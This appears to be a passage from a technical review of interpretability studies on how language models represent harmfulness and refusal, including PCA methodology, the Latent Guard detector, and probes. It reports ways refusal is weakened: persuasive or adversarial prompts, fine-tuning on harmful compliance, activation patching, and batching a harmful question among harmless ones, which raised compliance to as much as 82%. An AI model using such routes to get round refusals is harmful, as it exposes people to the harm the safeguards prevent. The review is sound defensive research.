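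Dherin and colleagues have since tried DRO on a newer model, Gemma 3 1B, as a comparison for their own method. They left out *L*ₕ and added an adjustable weight on the harmless questions. They tried 16 values of this weight and looked for versions of the prompt that reduced both compliance with harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones. They found 137 such versions on the data used for selection, and 88 of these also reduced both on new questions. One of the best had 8.9% compliance and 10.7% false refusals, compared with 13.8% and 19.6% for the written instruction. With a weight of zero, the model refused 61.5% of harmless requests, and with weights of 500 or more it complied with at least 21.9% of harmful ones. They tried no weights between 0 and 5, so none of the runs reproduces the original balance, in which both classes count equally. The experiment measures success by the model's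 replies, so it does not show what the refusal direction represents.

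## Harmfulness and refusal at two token positions

The requests in a typical plot are either harmful and refused or harmless and answered, so the clusters could reflect either the harmfulness of the request or the model's decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to find out which by studying harmful requests that models answered and harmless ones that they refused. For example, Llama 3 declined to explain how to "strangle options" to make money, although a strangle is an ordinary options trading strategy. This question should lie among the harmless requests if hidden states cluster by harmfulness, and among the refused ones if they cluster by decision.

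The study compares the hidden states of three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2) at two tokens, the last token of the user's instruction and the last post-instruction token. The second is also the last token of the whole input and the one used in most plots. The model has processed the full request by the time it reaches either token.

The researchers chose these positions because the tokens between them affect behaviour. When they left out the post-instruction tokens, the three models' refusal rates for harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3%, from 96% to 58.9% and from 98% to 81.3%. Some refusals therefore seem to depend on those tokens, though all three models still refused most of the requests without them. Leaving the tokens out also gives the model a format that was not in its chat training, which could disrupt its replies for other reasons.

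### The cluster score

At each layer and position, Zhao and colleagues averaged the hidden states of refused harmful requests to get one centre, *μ*₁, and those of accepted harmless requests to get another, *μ*₀. The score of a request with hidden state *h* is

*s*(*h*) = cos(*h*, *μ*₁) − cos(*h*, *μ*₀),

where cos is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A positive score places a request with the refused harmful ones, and a negative score places it with the accepted harmless ones. If the clusters follow harmfulness, accepted harmful requests should score above zero and refused harmless requests below it. If they follow refusal, the signs should be the other way round.

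This is a stronger test than looking at a PCA plot, because the score uses every dimension of the hidden state and not just two components. The score also reduces each hidden state to a position on a single axis, as one can see by writing it as

*s*(*h*) = (*h*/|*h*|) · (*μ*₁/|*μ*₁| − *μ*₀/|*μ*₀|),

but this axis depends on the difference between the two reference groups, whatever else varies among the prompts. The labels determine the axis, so a separation between the reference groups themselves would prove little. The disagreement cases play no part in setting the centres, which makes their placement a fair test. One weakness is that the score assigns every request to one of the two clusters, even if its hidden state resembles neither.

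### Opposite patterns at the two tokens

At the last instruction token, the average scores depend on whether the request is harmful. Accepted harmful requests group with refused harmful ones, and refused harmless requests group with harmless ones that the model answers. At the last post-instruction token, the scores instead depend on whether the model refuses. This change appears in the early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in the later layers of Llama 2. The authors suspect that Llama 2 is a weaker model and needs more layers to reach a decision, but they did not test this.

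They also scored the tokens in between and two tokens before the end of the instruction, averaging over layers 9 to 20. In all three models, the last instruction token was the only position where both kinds of disagreement case fell on the side that harmfulness predicts.

Zhao and colleagues may have used different accepted harmful requests at the two positions, because they determined acceptance separately for each. For the last instruction token, they ran the models without the post-instruction tokens, which made accepted requests easier to find. With the full template, the models refused nearly everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two sets of harmful requests, so the researchers added requests from SORRY-Bench, a broader collection that includes categories models often answer. The accepted requests may lie near the harmful centre at the instruction token partly because they resemble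 the requests that define it, and further away at the later token partly because they are milder. Scoring the same requests at both positions would remove this ambiguity. The problem affects the refused harmless requests less, since all of those came from XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words such as "kill".

Another problem with the last instruction token is that, unlike the post-instruction tokens, it differs between prompts. If harmful requests in a data set tend to end with a noun and harmless ones with a question mark, their hidden states will differ there for reasons unrelated to harm. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) checked a harm direction at this position in models from 75 pretraining runs. In 71 of the runs, the token that ended the instruction explained the projections onto that direction.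 These models have only 1 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Still, anyone who measures harmfulness at this position should make the harmful and harmless requests end with the same token.

### Reversing the meaning of "No"

Zhao and colleagues also ran steering experiments, because clustering alone does not show that the model uses the information that separates the clusters. Their harmfulness direction is the harmful centre minus the harmless centre at the last instruction token. Their refusal direction is the refused centre minus the accepted centre at the last post-instruction token. Adding either direction to the hidden states of harmless requests can make a model refuse them. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse 94% of these requests at its most effective layer, and the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. The harmfulness direction was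 much less effective than the refusal direction in Llama 2 and Qwen2.

The cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions averages about 0.1 in Llama 2, so they are nearly at right angles. This suggests that they represent different properties, but the directions come from different tokens, and a model might store a single property along different directions at different positions. Steering along both directions produces refusals, so refusals alone can't show whether the properties differ.

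The researchers therefore designed a task in which recognising harm should lead to an affirmative answer. They followed each request with a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. They then steered the model by adding or subtracting each direction. If a direction makes the model treat a harmless request as harmful, it should change the model's usual "No" to "Certainly", whereas a direction that only makes refusal-like words more likely should leave the answer unchanged.

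In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", and subtracting it from harmful requests changed them from "Certainly" to "No". Adding the refusal direction to harmless requests generally left the answer at "No". Subtracting it from harmful requests did not produce "No", the answer expected if the model then treated them as harmless. Llama 3 gave consistent results with a differently worded question. Adding the harmfulness direction can therefore make a model decline an ordinary request, yet answer "Certainly" in this task. A direction that only promoted refusal words could not do both, so this is the study's best evidence that the direction concerns harm.

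The evidence about the refusal direction is less clear. A "No" here answers the question rather than refusing to answer it, so the experiment does not show that the direction represents declining to help. The researchers also added the refusal direction to all input tokens, because it otherwise had almost no effect, whereas they added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. Adding the refusal direction at the last token may push the reply directly towards words like "No" and hide any simultaneous increase in perceived harm.

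Harmfulness directions also vary with the kind of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. When the researchers subtracted this category's harmfulness direction from its requests in the question task, the model always answered "No". When they subtracted the direction for political campaigning instead, it answered "No" for only 32% of the same requests. A PCA of last-instruction-token states from many categories may therefore spread harmfulness over more components than a plot can show.

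Later work found a similar separation in newer models. *HARC* measured the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and reports the same structure across five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions diverge most in the late layers. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) used paired harmful and harmless requests to find a harmfulness direction in OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS. This direction separated the two groups with a *d*′ of 5.01. If each group's values are normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the means would misclassify only about 0.6% of each group. The harmfulness direction had a cosine similarity of 0.16 with the refusal direction. These figures support there being two directions, but a low cosine similarity doesn't show what either one represents.

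### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness score into a detector called Latent Guard. It averages *s*(*h*) over all layers at the last instruction token and flags a request if the average is positive. The centres come from 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The detector needs no second model and gives its result before the chat model starts to reply. The researchers compared it with Llama Guard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter safety classifier. The table gives the percentage of requests each detector classified correctly, with Latent Guard first.

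| Test requests | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with an automatically generated ending | 100 / 100 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100 / 97.8 |
| Harmful, with persuasive wording | 41.6 / 0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Harmful, within an adversarial template | 100 / 76.0 | 100 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmless but refused | 100 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |
| Harmful but accepted | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |

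The results for Llama Guard vary between columns because each chat model misbehaved on different requests, which gave each its own test sets.

The last row shows that more than 40% of the harmful requests that Llama 3 and Qwen2 accepted received a negative harmfulness score. The models may have failed to recognise these requests as harmful, or the requests, which came from SORRY-Bench, may involve different kinds of harm from those used to compute the centre. Accepted harmful requests score as harmful on average, but this does not show that a model recognised the harm in a particular request.

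Latent Guard also did worse on unfamiliar data. On ToxicChat, a set of user messages to a chatbot, the Qwen2 and Llama 3 versions caught 34.0% and 31.7% of unsafe messages, against 47.2% for Llama Guard. The Llama 2 version caught 72.7% but correctly passed only 35.3% of safe messages, so its threshold of zero was wrong for this data set. On OpenAI's moderation data, the Qwen2 version caught between 20% and 51% of unsafe messages, depending on the category. Adding a few examples from each category to the harmful cluster raised this to between 83% and 95%. The paper notes that Latent Guard had far less training data than Llama Guard and that the comparison may be unfair to it.

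They also trained the models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the requests' harmfulness scores barely changed. In one respect, this comparison is cleaner than the original, because the requests stay the same and only the model's decision changes.

### Decisions that depend on the template

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (2025), Leong, Yin and colleagues argue that refusal shows up at the post-instruction tokens because safety training leads models to decide whether to refuse based on information gathered there. They call this tendency template-anchored safety alignment. They studied six chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, pairing each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length in tokens.

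They first measured how much of the last token's attention went to the instruction and how much went to the template in each of the models' attention heads, the parallel units of an attention module. Harmful requests shifted attention strongly towards the template in some heads and, less often, strongly away from it. In one Llama 3 head, attention focused on the word "tea" in a harmless request but on the template's word "assistant" in a harmful one.

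Attention weights do not establish influence, so the researchers used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's computation on one input with the corresponding part from another. While a model processed a harmful request, they replaced what its attention heads read from either the instruction or the template with the equivalent from a harmless request. Patching the template in a few important heads moved the last token's state substantially towards compliance. Patching the instruction had much less effect in most of the models, even across many heads. The template tokens come after the request, so their hidden states contain information about it. When the researchers kept patching the template as the models replied, the models often complied with harmful requests.

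The first patching experiment used a measure of compliance closely related to the plots. Leong and colleagues took the difference in means between harmless and harmful requests at the last token of the final layer and measured each state's position along it. This direction separated the two groups with an average accuracy of 98.7%. But in such sets models refuse nearly all the harmful requests and few of the harmless ones, so the direction may represent harmfulness, refusal or both. Leong and colleagues say that the template region collects information about harmfulness, whereas Zhao and colleagues would call most of it information about refusal. The patching results fit both accounts, although the changed replies show that the information affects behaviour.

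*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) provides less direct evidence that the template matters. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. A small Llama model lost its safety behaviour faster when distilled with the chat template than without it. This result is based on the model's replies, so it does not show where in the model the decision to refuse forms.

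### Reading overlap at the last token

Most published plots use the last post-instruction token, where hidden states mainly reflect the coming decision. If a harmful request appears among harmless ones in such a plot, the model may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised it and be about to comply anyway. Zhao and colleagues found signs of both in prompts designed to get round refusals. Several kinds of prompt lowered the refusal score while the harmfulness score sometimes stayed high. Persuasive wording sometimes made the harmfulness score negative as well. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher needs another measurement, such as the harmfulness score at the last instruction token.

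That measurement is not yet dependable for every kind of prompt. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, which tests models on encoded requests, tried to distinguish recognition from refusal with a probe. The paper withdraws the result and calls the question the most valuable one it leaves open. The measurement of refusal is also uncertain. When *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) held harmfulness fixed, it found no single direction that separated refusal from compliance, although a probe on the full hidden state predicted the decision with a score of about 0.85.

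The hidden state at the last token also reflects more than the decision to refuse or answer. In the safety-prompt study's final-layer plot of openchat-3.5, harmful questions were separated from harmless ones even though the model often answered the harmful ones. This need not conflict with Zhao and colleagues' results, because a hidden state can be closer to the centre of the accepted harmless requests than to the centre of the refused harmful ones and still differ from both in another direction.

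## What is special about the last layer

The final-layer state at the last token determines the first token of the reply. Two groups of prompts whose replies begin with different words must therefore differ in this state, even if the model makes no other distinction between them.

### Clusters as opening words

Suppose that a model always produces its highest-scoring token, and that it begins every refusal with "I" and every answer with "Here". Let *z* be the normalised final-layer state at the last token. For every refused prompt, "I" has a higher score than "Here", so

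(*u*_I − *u*_Here) · *z* > 0,

and for every answered prompt the same product is negative. A flat boundary therefore separates the two groups perfectly. One can deduce this from the replies without looking at a single hidden state, so a probe with perfect accuracy here would reveal nothing new about the model. Real openings vary more than this, especially those of answers, but the refusals of Llama-3 8B in the *SDialog* study come close.

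The argument guarantees a separation somewhere in the full space, but not on the first two components. A researcher can use token scores to check whether a component reflects the opening word. Moving *z* by a distance *a* along a direction *v* changes the score of token *t* by *a*(*u*ₜ · *v*), so sorting the vocabulary by *u*ₜ · *v* gives the tokens whose scores rise most towards each end of the axis. If "I" and "Sorry" are at one end and "Here" and "To" at the other, the axis reflects the opening of the reply at least in part. For the difference in means δ, *u*ₜ · δ is the average score of token *t* in one group minus its average score in the other.

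Kazei made such a list for a refusal direction in Qwen3-1.7B, using the weights of a final-layer probe rather than a principal component. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all variants of "as", and the eleventh was "there". Nearly all the model's refusals begin "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and "There" is the second most common opening. The lowest-scoring tokens had no recognisable theme, and neither did the tokens for a layer 18 direction he had fitted to whether answers were correct. Kazei concludes that the probe detects the word the model is about to produce, but he did not test whether safety refusals in the same model use the same direction.

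Kazei found that the line between the group means also reflects differences in topic and in how recent the events are. Because this line lies almost entirely in the plane of his PCA plot, the clusters reflect more than the opening word, but the additional differences are in the questions, not in the decision to refuse.

His steering experiments show how much refusal depends on the first word. When he pushed the hidden states of 30 wrongly answered questions towards refusal, the model refused only 30% of them, even when every reply opened like a refusal. One reply began "As of 2024" and went on to name the wrong director for the film *Emilia Pérez*. When he left the hidden states alone and made the model begin with "As", it refused 37% of the same questions, and it refused 27% when made to begin with "No". With 30 questions, these rates are too close to tell apart, so the direction may affect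 refusal only through the first word.

A stricter check compares only prompts whose replies start with the same token. Kazei found a natural case in Llama 3.2 3B, where all 12 wrong answers he tested opened with refusal words such as "I'm not aware of" before the model answered anyway. Any separation between those 12 and the true refusals would have to come from something other than the opening. The plot of openchat-3.5 in the safety-prompt study may be a similar case. That model often answered the harmful questions, so different opening words seem a less likely explanation for its clusters.

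### Different axes, identical outputs

PCA ranks directions by variance, and variance depends on the units of each axis. For the state after the final normalisation, the model's outputs leave those units open. Take any invertible matrix *A*, replace every state *z* by *Az*, and replace every unembedding row *u*ₜ by *A*⁻ᵀ*u*ₜ (the transposed inverse of *A*, applied to *u*ₜ). The new score is

(*A*⁻ᵀ*u*ₜ)ᵀ(*Az*) = *u*ₜᵀ*A*⁻¹*Az* = *u*ₜᵀ*z*,

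which is the old score. Every prediction stays the same, for every prompt and every token.

In the two-axis example from the start of the report, with equal groups, the variance was 5 along the refusal axis and 4 along an unrelated one. Let *A* double the second axis and leave the first unchanged. Doubling multiplies variance by four, so the variance along the second axis becomes 16. To compensate, the unembedding weights on that axis are half as large. A state at (2, 1.5) moves to (2, 3), and a token with weights (3, 1) now has weights (3, 0.5).

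| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Variance on refusal axis | 5 | 5 |
| Variance on unrelated axis | 4 | 16 |
| PC1 | refusal axis | unrelated axis |
| Explained variance of PC1 | 56% | 76% |
| Score of the example token | 3 × 2 + 1 × 1.5 = 7.5 | 3 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 7.5 |
| Gap between group means, in within-group standard deviations | 4 | 4 |

A plot of PC1 alone would show two clusters in the original model and none in the rescaled one, although the two models give identical replies. The last row is the same in both columns because *A* stretches the gap between the groups and the scatter within them together. This is true of any invertible *A* if we measure the gap along the direction that best separates the groups. The token list for the difference in means does not change either.

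In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) generalise this observation. If a change to the weights alters a measured quantity but not the function the model computes, that quantity is a property of the particular weights and not of the function. Their audit of common measurements finds that the leading principal components are preserved only under rotations and uniform stretching, a restriction that does not apply to a difference in means. They accept the objection that training produces one definite set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about that model, but reply that anyone who wants to generalise from that geometry must show that it recurs across training runs.

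The choice of *A* is least restricted after the final normalisation. Before that step, stretching one axis would change the length by which the model divides the state, and new unembedding weights could not undo that for every prompt. Rotating the states or stretching all axes equally would still be possible, but neither changes the shape of a PCA plot. Models such as Qwen3-1.7B use one matrix both for the unembedding and for the tokens' starting vectors, so one would have to store two copies before rescaling the unembedding.

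A researcher can also choose the units on principle. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that training depends on the states and the unembedding only through the output probabilities, so it does not single out an inner product (the rule that defines lengths and angles). They propose one in which concepts that can vary independently, such as whether a word is English or French and whether it refers to a man or a woman, are at right angles. Their estimate uses Σ, the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows across the vocabulary. In the matching geometry for hidden states, the squared distance between *z*₁ and *z*₂ is

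(*z*₁ − *z*₂)ᵀΣ(*z*₁ − *z*₂).

This equals the variance, across the vocabulary, of the difference between the two states' scores. If *A* stretches the states, Σ shrinks to match, so the distance stays the same. PCA with this distance gives the same plot, up to overall size, as PCA on all token scores after subtracting each prompt's average score.

That solves the problem of units, but the distance counts every token in the vocabulary equally, however rare. It also measures hidden states only by their effect on the next token, which ties the plot even more closely to opening words. The choice is not unique either, because the condition of independence leaves one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1. Their experiments with Llama 2 support the proposal, but a reply, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, reports that the right angles appear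 practically everywhere, including between concepts that should not have them. For a study of refusal, it may be enough to draw the plot in both geometries and check whether the clusters appear in each.

### Normalisation and standardising

According to Kazei, the Hugging Face library, which many researchers use to run open models, returns the raw output of every block except the last, whose output it returns after normalisation. A component that seems to change abruptly in the final layer may therefore have changed because of the normalisation rather than the last block.

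Qwen3 normalises a state *x* of *d* numbers by

norm(*x*) = *g* ⊙ *x* / rms(*x*), with rms(*x*) = |*x*|/√*d*,

where *g* holds one learned weight per coordinate and ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. The division removes differences in overall length. In Qwen3-1.7B, these differences depend on the type of reply: before normalisation, the lengths have a standard deviation of 89 for refusals, 184 for wrong answers and 312 for correct ones, around averages of roughly 1,640. Multiplying by *g* then stretches some coordinates more than others, which is exactly the kind of change that PCA is sensitive to.

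The library's last state is already normalised, so a researcher who normalises it again before applying the unembedding will multiply by *g* twice and get the wrong scores. Kazei fitted his direction to normalised states but passed it through the normalisation again to obtain his token list. This matches his steering experiments, in which he added the direction before the normalisation. For an axis in a plot of the stored states, the correct token scores would come from multiplying the axis by the unembedding alone.

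Kazei also fitted the same probe to the final state before and after normalisation. The two probes classified refusals and wrong answers with 88.9% and 89.4% accuracy respectively, but their directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.49. When used for steering at the same strength, the pre-normalisation direction made 41% of replies open like refusals, while the post-normalisation direction made 92% do so. Probes with similar accuracy can therefore find directions that play different roles in the model.

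Another way to set the units is to standardise, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation so that all have a variance of 1 and no single one can dominate. This cancels any stretching along individual coordinates, but not the effect of a matrix *A* that mixes them. It can also remove the larger variance that put a group difference on PC1. If the two axes of the example were coordinates, their variances of 5 and 4 would both become 1, and PC1 would be undetermined. In real hidden states, many coordinates vary together, and standardised PCA favours whatever variation most of them share. Directions found on standardised data also need converting back to the original scale before use. *EmoRSS* (2026), which deals with false refusals caused by emotional wording, trains its probe on standardised states and then converts the probe's weights in this way.

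### A few very large coordinates

Some coordinates of a hidden state are far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found extreme values in a few fixed coordinates, such as coordinates 1415 and 2533 in Llama 2 7B. In that model they occur at the first token and at a full stop or line break, if the text contains one. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that these values emerge at a particular layer and then stay nearly constant through the middle layers, whatever the input.

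PCA subtracts the mean, so a coordinate with the same huge value for every prompt does not affect the plot. But a huge coordinate that varies by even a few percent can dominate it. Suppose one of 2,048 coordinates has a mean of about 1,000 and a standard deviation of 5%, or 50. Its variance is then 2,500. If the other 2,047 each have a variance of 1 and all the coordinates vary independently, that one coordinate accounts for 55% of the total variance, and PC1 is almost identical to it.

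Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect in ten models on text from Wikipedia. In the middle layers, PC1 accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance across tokens. Excluding the first token of each text reduced its share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it was still 99.7%. Plots of the last token leave out the first, so they should be fairly safe from the effect in models like Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a researcher would have to check whether the last token is affected. Position also matters in older models. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found outlier coordinates at every token of GPT2-Medium, with the most extreme values at the first.

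The size of hidden-state values differs widely between model families. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whereas in Llama-3-8B they grew gradually and reached only 30 to 40 in the final layers. Models with large values in their middle layers needed only one or two components there to explain 50% to 90% of the variance, while the others needed hundreds. A high explained variance in a middle-layer plot may therefore reflect the model family more than the prompts. The final layer may be less affected, as Delisle and Tan found that PC1 explained a much smaller share of the variance there in Pythia-1.4B.

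Outliers also distort cosine similarities. Delisle and Tan trace this effect to work by Timkey and van Schijndel on "rogue dimensions". *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) extracted directions for negation in several languages and found that outlier coordinates made the directions from two Gemma models look much more alike than they otherwise would. The study sets these coordinates to zero before comparing directions. Zhao and colleagues compute their cluster score from cosines of hidden states without first subtracting a mean, so a large coordinate common to all prompts would push every cosine towards 1 and shrink the differences between them.

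A researcher can check a PCA plot by looking at the weights that make up PC1. If one or two coordinates account for nearly all of PC1, the researcher can remove them and fit the components again. Any clusters that disappear depended on those coordinates. The separation may still be meaningful, but the researcher needs to explain why those coordinates differ between the groups.

### Which layer to plot

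The layer where groups separate best seems to depend on what distinguishes them. In Kazei's data, probes could identify questions about recent events from early layers onwards. In Qwen3-1.7B, the probes' accuracy at telling refusals from wrong answers kept rising up to the last block, while accuracy for correct answers peaked in the middle. The refusal probe was also most accurate in the last layer of Llama 3.2 3B, but in Gemma 2 2B it peaked at layer 19 of 26. It makes sense that a property of the reply would become clear in later layers than a property of the question.

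In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used linear classifiers to study last-token states from 11 models. Abstracts from different sciences became easier to separate towards the final layers. For harmful and harmless requests, they used the final layer because they found the clusters clearest there, although the layer-by-layer curves in their main text are for other kinds of prompt. They left out two-dimensional plots of the topics, arguing that such plots often distort high-dimensional geometry.

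An experiment by Saglam and colleagues supports the suspicion about opening words. They gave chat models the same questions with and without a sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning. Adding this sentence, about 15 tokens long, separated the hidden states more consistently than scientific topic did. They suggest that the instruction tightens the clusters by making replies more uniform, with openings such as "Let's analyze each option". Stock refusals could tighten the cluster of refused requests in the same way.

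*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) followed refusal words through the 28 blocks of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the states of earlier layers. It examined 17 refusals at the points in the replies where the words occur. "Sorry" was never the top-ranked token before block 22, but it was in all 17 by block 23. The authors caution that this does not locate the decision to refuse. The result does suggest that middle-layer plots are less likely than last-layer plots to separate prompts merely by the word about to appear. Zhao and colleagues found states grouped by the model's decision in the early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2, so differences related to refusal can exist well before the refusal words reach the top of the ranking.

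This is one reason many studies prefer middle layers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) rejects candidate directions that are too close to the unembedding vectors of words such as "I" and "As". Removing such a direction could stop refusals just by blocking those words, and the aim was to find something more general.

Steering is also more limited at the final layer, where a change to the hidden state directly affects only the first token of the reply. A change in a middle layer passes through the remaining blocks, and attention can draw on the results when the model produces later tokens. Kazei's results are consistent with steering being more effective in a middle layer, but do not establish it. A push at layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B turned 87% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 30% for the final-layer push in Qwen3-1.7B, but the Gemma push was about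 six times as long as a typical hidden state. Pushes shorter than the hidden state achieved 30% and 40%. The two models also differ in many ways other than the layer steered.

Looking at every layer and then choosing the one with the clearest clusters introduces a bias. Kazei notes that the best of 29 layers will have a slightly inflated accuracy even if there is no signal. In one of his comparisons, nearly every layer was within one standard deviation of the best. With clearly harmful and clearly harmless prompts, accuracy may be close to 100% in many layers, so which layer scores highest means little. It is fairer to choose the layer using one set of prompts and draw the plot using another.

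The last layer remains the right place to study how a reply will begin. Any direction in it translates exactly into token scores, whereas in earlier layers the translation is approximate because later blocks still change the state. Comparing the last layer with a middle layer is also useful. If harmful and harmless requests separate in the middle layer but have nearly the same token scores at the end, the model has computed a difference between them that does not affect the first word of its reply.

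## Several questions in one prompt

*Safety in Batches?* (August 2026), which places new prompts on axes fitted to anchor data, studies batch prompting, in which a user sends several questions in one prompt to save computation. Models refuse harmful questions less reliably in this format. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2% of 100 harmful questions when each was sent alone and 55% when each was sent with eleven harmless ones. The figures were 0% and 65% for Phi-4-14B, and 2% and 82% for Qwen-3-8B. Length alone does not explain the effect, because padding Qwen-3-8B's batches with irrelevant text, from about 900 tokens to 4,000, did not raise compliance.

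### Batches on borrowed axes

The anchors are the "How to" questions of Zheng and colleagues. The study presumably takes their hidden states at the last token, as in its other whole-prompt measurements. It computes the mean *a* and the axes *V* from the anchors alone, then uses them to project the batches. For each model, it plots the layer where PC1 explains the most variance.

| Model | Layer plotted | Anchor variance on PC1 | Layer of the refusal direction |
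|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 67.9% | 12 |
| Phi-4-14B | 17 | 67.2% | 16 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 24 | 74.1% | 20 |

The variance shares are high partly because the study chose layers with high shares. This selection rule doesn't use the labels, so it doesn't directly favour layers that separate harmful from harmless prompts. It could also pick a layer where a few very large coordinates dominate.

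The plots show each batch size as one dot, placed at the average position of its batches. As the batch grows, the dot moves from the harmful cluster towards the harmless one. *Safety in Batches?* concludes that the model increasingly perceives the input as harmless. But an average halfway between the clusters could come from batches that all lie halfway, or from two groups of batches, one in each cluster. The second is quite possible in Llama-3.1-8B, which complied with about half of the harmful questions in batches of 12. Plotting the batches individually, coloured by the model's reply, would distinguish the two cases. The plots also include no batches of only harmless questions. If those landed in the same place as the harmful batches, the position would reflect the format and not a failure to register harm.

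The study also computes a refusal score, the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the last token and a refusal direction. The direction is a difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts, selected for its effect on refusal. The score falls as batches grow, and falls further when the harmless questions are maths problems than when they relate to the harmful question's topic.

However, a cosine can fall either because the component along the refusal direction shrinks or because the rest of the state grows. For example, a state with a component of 3 along the refusal direction and 4 at right angles to it has length 5 and a cosine of 0.6. If the other component grows to 9, the cosine drops to 3/√90, or about 0.32, although the component along the refusal direction is still 3. This could still weaken refusal, because the next block normalises the state before using it. Reporting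 the component along the refusal direction as well as the cosine would distinguish the two cases.

As a further test, the researchers used direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer one reply over another, to retrain Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-14B on batches. Compliance fell below 1% in both models, and the average position of the batches moved back towards the harmful cluster. The refusal score rose from 0.147 to 0.404, on a scale where single harmless prompts score 0 and single harmful ones score 1.

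After retraining, the batches therefore still scored closer to harmless prompts, even though the models now refused nearly every harmful question. One likely reason is that a good reply to a batch declines one question and answers the rest. The reply may open with the answer to a maths problem, and the model can compute the refusal when the reply reaches the harmful question, because it can still attend to that question. A low refusal score at the end of a batch is therefore weaker evidence that the model will comply than the same score at the end of a single question.

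### Where recognition of harm fades

If a batch falls among harmless prompts, the model may never have detected the harm, or it may have detected it at the harmful question without carrying the information to the end of the prompt. To distinguish these cases, the researchers trained two probes on layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B, one on the last token of the harmful question and the other on the last token of the whole prompt. They used 520 harmful and 520 harmless single prompts, holding out a fifth for testing. The probes classified 99.5% and 100% of the held-out prompts correctly.

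On batches, the probe at the harmful question gave an average probability of harm of 0.907. The probe at the end gave lower values as the batches grew:

| Questions in the batch | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm at the end of the prompt | 0.846 | 0.669 | 0.422 | 0.391 | 0.171 |

This favours the second explanation. The plot has no measurement from the harmful question, so it could not have provided this evidence. The result also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness shows up at the end of the instruction and the coming decision at the end of the template. In ordinary prompts with a single question, the two go together, so the probe at the end of the template may have learned to detect a coming refusal. Its falling values could then mean that the model is less likely to open with a refusal, rather than that it no longer represents the harm.

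The high value at the harmful question should also be interpreted cautiously. Attention draws only on earlier tokens, so adding questions after the harmful one cannot change the hidden state there or this probe's output. It would be more informative to apply the probe to the harmless questions in the same batches. If it also gave them high values, 0.907 would mean little. The training prompts come from AdvBench and the instruction set Alpaca, which differ in style as well as harmfulness. Accuracy on single prompts also doesn't establish that either probe works on batches.

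*Safety in Batches?* offers some separate evidence that the model does not simply overlook the harmful question. Attention to that question was higher when the model complied than when it refused. However, complying could itself have raised the attention, since a model has to draw on a question to answer it.

Layer 17 is roughly the middle of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 blocks, so the clusters are less likely to reflect only the opening word of the reply. However, the remaining blocks can still bring information from the harmful question to the last token, so harm that is hard to detect at that token at layer 17 might be easy to detect at layer 25. Repeating the end-of-prompt probe at every later layer would test this.

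The position of unusual prompts can change considerably with depth. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026), adversarial prompts that obtained harmful answers lay between the harmful and harmless clusters at layer 5 and had moved towards the harmful cluster by layer 10. Plotting only layer 5 would therefore lead to a different explanation of why the model complied than plotting only layer 10.

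### When a new point lands between the clusters

Lin, He and colleagues had already used the same anchor data for this purpose in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024). They fitted axes to the final-layer states of the 200 questions and projected several kinds of adversarial prompt onto them. For Llama-2-7B, the first two components explained 46.4% and 4.0% of the anchor variance. Differences between the harmful and harmless groups made up 86% of the variance in these two components, and so at least 43% of the total. In Gemma-7B, they made up only 8% of the total, and the clusters were much less distinct.

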